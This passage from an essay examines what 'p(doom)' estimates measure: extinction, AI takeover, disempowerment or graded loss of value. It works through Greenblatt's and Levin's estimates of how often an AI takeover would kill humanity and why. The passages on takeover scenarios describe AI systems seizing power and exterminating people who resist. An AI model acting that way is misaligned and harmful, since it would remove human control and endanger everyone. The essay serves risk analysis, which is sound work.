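The top row adds up to the extinction figure, 5%, and the right-hand column adds up to a threshold figure, 20%. The grid can't give the graded figure, an expected loss of 26%, because it puts the 30% chance of milder damage in the same box as complete success. Counting the right-hand column as a total loss and the left-hand column as no loss gives only 20%.

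### Asking about actions and conditions

Yudkowsky also wants people to stop exchanging these numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that p(doom) has become something like an astrological sign. He objects that few people have the training to give such a number meaningfully, and that a useful figure would depend on what people do. He would rather ask what minimum policy is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

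His question specifies the outcome, but human extinction is a narrow one. If the question is taken literally, a policy that let AI systems take over would be sufficient as long as it ensured that they kept some humans alive. Commenters also wondered whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero.

One commenter's main complaint about p(doom) was that it could refer to AI takeover, human extinction, human extinction due to takeover, or the loss of all value in the future. If four of the five percentage points of extinction in the worked example come through a takeover, the answers would be 19%, 5%, 4% and 5% respectively. The list still omits the expected loss of 26%, because "the loss of all value" is an event and leaves out partial losses.

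The commenter thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for someone's probability of AI takeover, but found conditional probabilities more useful in practice, such as the chance of a bad outcome if AI systems turn out to be scheming and developers respond in a particular way. The post similarly suggests separating the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, using present techniques, from the overall chance of doom.

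Stating the condition doesn't guarantee that others will repeat it. Another commenter predicted "repeated frustrating interactions" in which one person quotes the conditional answer and someone else mistakes it for a forecast. Something similar has happened with Karnofsky's 10–90% in Wikipedia's table.

### A chart instead of a number

*AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger, 2023) offers a one-page chart for people to fill in and post online. It has about a dozen short statements, most of them about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People mark how likely they think each statement is. The chart also refers to the probabilities a reasonable and informed person could hold.

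The chart has separate questions for several things that p(doom) combines: whether STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 or by 2100, whether AI systems will be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, and whether they will do so. Someone who gives 90% for STEM+ AI by 2100 and 20% for disempowerment once it exists has a threshold figure of 18%. Another question is whether the future would go about as well, or better, if AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe itself, but none is directly about the chance of extinction.

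That last question matters for a graded figure, since it bears on how much value extinction would lose. But it can't supply the loss. A commenter imagined that a future run by AI had a 1% chance of being great and a 99% chance of being mediocre, while a human future had a 40% chance of being great and a 60% chance of being mediocre. What probability should this person enter? If the two are independent, the chance that the AI future is at least as good is

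$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.6 \approx 60\%$$

If a mediocre future is worth a tenth of a great one, however, the AI future has an expected value of 0.109 and the human one 0.46. The same person therefore expects extinction to lose 76% of the value, although the 60% figure makes them sound as if they don't mind extinction much.

Comments on the chart show that even a short, specific statement can need a lot of explanation. Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, gave 99% for STEM+ AI existing by 2035 and 1% for its existing by 2100. When asked if this was a contradiction, Tang said that human scientists would improve significantly in the meantime, so AI would presumably no longer be better than the best of them. Others were unsure whether a takeover by a well-behaved AI counted as disempowerment. The post about Yudkowsky's thread describes the chart as too complex for anything but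 an occasional survey.

### Converting takeover into extinction

Someone who has only a takeover figure can convert it, given an estimate of how often takeovers end in extinction. With T for takeover and E for extinction,

$$P(E) = P(T)\,P(E \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(E \mid \text{not } T)$$

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction given a takeover at around 25%, and expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time. A 20% chance of takeover would therefore mean a 5% chance of extinction through takeover and an expected loss of 10% of living people. If extinction also has a 2% chance in the 80% of futures without a takeover, that adds 1.6 percentage points, bringing the total chance of extinction to 6.6%.

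Greenblatt argues that if an AI had all the power and no reason to keep anyone alive, humans would die, probably as a side effect of rapid industrial expansion. But keeping them alive would delay the expansion by perhaps less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, either because the AI cares a little about humans or because some other party, such as aliens it later meets, would give it something in return for keeping them alive. Allowing for impatient, competing or irrational AIs, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

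He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people and 5% for a takeover that exterminates humanity in order to succeed, and rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. That brings expected deaths to roughly half:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Christiano's 2023 list fits this fairly well, since he puts the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at half that, 11%.

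Other people give very different conditional estimates. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care about us even a little at no more than 10–15%. By Greenblatt's reasoning, that would make extinction at least 85% likely after a takeover.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so an AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. He gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, 8% to AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to AI killing fewer than 1%. He puts expected deaths if AI takes over at about 89% of people.

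That 89% seems to depend on what counts as a takeover. If takeovers in the 8% group kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths in the first two groups are 33 points (29 plus 4) out of 37, or 89%. So Levin appears to leave out takeovers in which nearly everyone survives, while Greenblatt's definition includes them. If so, 29 out of 37 takeovers, or 78%, lead to extinction or near-extinction.

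The table applies these estimates to a 20% chance of takeover. Greenblatt mentions 10% and 90% as examples of how far people might differ. The last column assumes that extinction destroys all of the future's value, that any other takeover destroys 80% of it, and that nothing else reduces it.

| Chance of extinction given takeover | Chance of extinction through takeover | Expected loss of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
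| 10% | 2% | 16.4% |
| 25% (Greenblatt) | 5% | 17% |
| 78% (Levin, including a tiny remnant) | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 18% | 19.6% |

The extinction figure rises ninefold from top to bottom, while the graded figure rises by about a fifth. Anyone who publishes a converted extinction figure should therefore also publish the conditional estimate, since the converted figure may depend mostly on it.

The definitions also have to match. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent. He doesn't count it as a takeover if AI systems acquire power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, so his 25% can't be applied to a takeover figure that includes such peaceful handovers.

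### When a low number hides a large loss

Most of the examples so far make a number sound worse than it was. A writer on LessWrong argues that the confusion can also make the outlook sound better than it is, and describes this as a motte and bailey, in which someone enjoys the benefits of a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity will probably keep most of its potential, and the modest one is that doom, in the sense of extinction or something close to it, is unlikely. The writer points out that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

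The writer gives the example of a future in which AI systems take nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies we could reach and leave humanity the Solar System. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but it is plausibly an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The writer therefore proposes dropping the word "doom" and stating the chance of permanent disempowerment alongside the chance of extinction.

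Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of this Solar System future at 90%. If the baseline is a future in which humanity has most of those galaxies, the expected loss is close to 95%. If the baseline is the life people have now, the Solar System future may involve no loss, and the expected loss is about 5%. The extinction figure is accurate in both cases but reassuring only with the second baseline.

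Several commenters preferred that second baseline. One thought it absurd to lump the loss of resources we don't have together with the violent death of everyone alive. Another noted that a future which achieved only 1% of our potential could still be unbelievably good, and suggested a fixed standard instead, under which a future would count as extremely bad if its total value were no more than a thousand times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024. This threshold wouldn't depend on how many galaxies are within reach.

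The writer names one possible case of the manoeuvre. Ben Mann of Anthropic put his "x-risk" at 0–10% in an interview, which would be an unusual view if he meant the term in Bostrom's sense. He may have meant extinction, as many people do, which would make this a misunderstanding rather than a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. The writer also describes the opposite case, in which someone announces a very high p(doom) but thinks extinction is only about 50% likely.

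### The case for a single number

The main advantage of a single number is that people can exchange it in seconds. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people mean different things by the term and that the meme isn't worth spreading, but argues that asking for the number quickly shows what a conversation should be about. In the writer's view, someone at an AI company who answers below 1% probably hasn't encountered the arguments for concern. With someone who answers 80%, the useful topic is what a person in that position should do.

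The post mostly defends asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which is a clearer question than p(doom). It also shows how easily that question is confused with the question of existential threat. Its writer cites Hinton as thinking there is a more than 50% chance that AI kills everyone on the planet, but Hinton's words to METR were about the "existential threat".

The host of Doom Debates, an interview show that asks guests for their p(doom), estimates that the answer may carry only about one bit of information: whether a guest is somewhere between 10% and 90% or very confident either way. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, the host found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Different definitions could hardly explain that gap. If Tegmark had meant takeover and Ball extinction, they could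 agree only if fewer than about one takeover in 900 ended in extinction. Different definitions could fully explain a gap between 5% and 20%, however, given Greenblatt's conditional estimate.

For some decisions, it hardly matters which outcome an estimate refers to. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* holds that a 5% chance of "extinction or catastrophe" is more than enough reason to try to pause AI development, and that differences above that level generally don't change what people should do. Someone who puts extinction at 10% and takeover at 30% is above 5% on either estimate. Someone who puts them at 2% and 15% is above it only if a takeover counts as a catastrophe.

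Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether extinction follows 10% or 90% of takeovers. This is reasonable for someone trying to protect the long-run future, as the last column of the table suggests. The same goes for Christiano's 2019 estimate of the value of alignment work. But an economist like Jones, who needs a death rate, would get very different answers from the top and bottom rows.

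### Whether any version should guide policy

Rewording the estimates would not answer an objection from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable model, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of technology and governance. The third is to rely on personal judgement, but judgements varied widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament even though the question was clear. A high estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least a hundred times a low estimate among superforecasters.

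They add that a forecaster's track record doesn't settle whom to trust, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, the better one would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead on a standard logarithmic score. Scoring both on the same events would cut this to very roughly a hundred thousand, still far more than anyone makes.

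If they are right, a graded figure is at least as questionable as an extinction figure, because it requires probabilities for several unprecedented outcomes and a judgement of how much value would be lost in each.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related complaint that no observation could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong. It compares AI researchers, whose estimates run from 0% to 99%, to cardiologists who disagree that widely about one patient's scans. Some of the disagreement is real, but the comparison assumes that the researchers are all estimating the chance of the same event. The essay cites a mean of about 14% among surveyed researchers without saying what they were asked. That figure matches the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

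People who use these numbers reply that doing so helps expose mistakes. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread said that writing down several probabilities lets people check them against one another. For example, only the numbers in the AI Impacts surveys revealed that respondents rated a disaster from losing control of AI as more likely than a disaster from AI in general. Such a check can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief is wrong.

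Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts in academic work or in private decisions, so they needn't disagree with a researcher who uses a takeover estimate to choose a project. For governments, they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Another critic said they treated an unknowable risk as a low one, and listed reasons why estimates might be too high but none why they might be too low.

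They had anticipated the second part of that criticism. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate have to justify it, so biases that inflate the number matter more than biases that lower it. This puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI development, but someone who thinks that building superintelligence itself puts other people at risk without their consent would put it on the developers.
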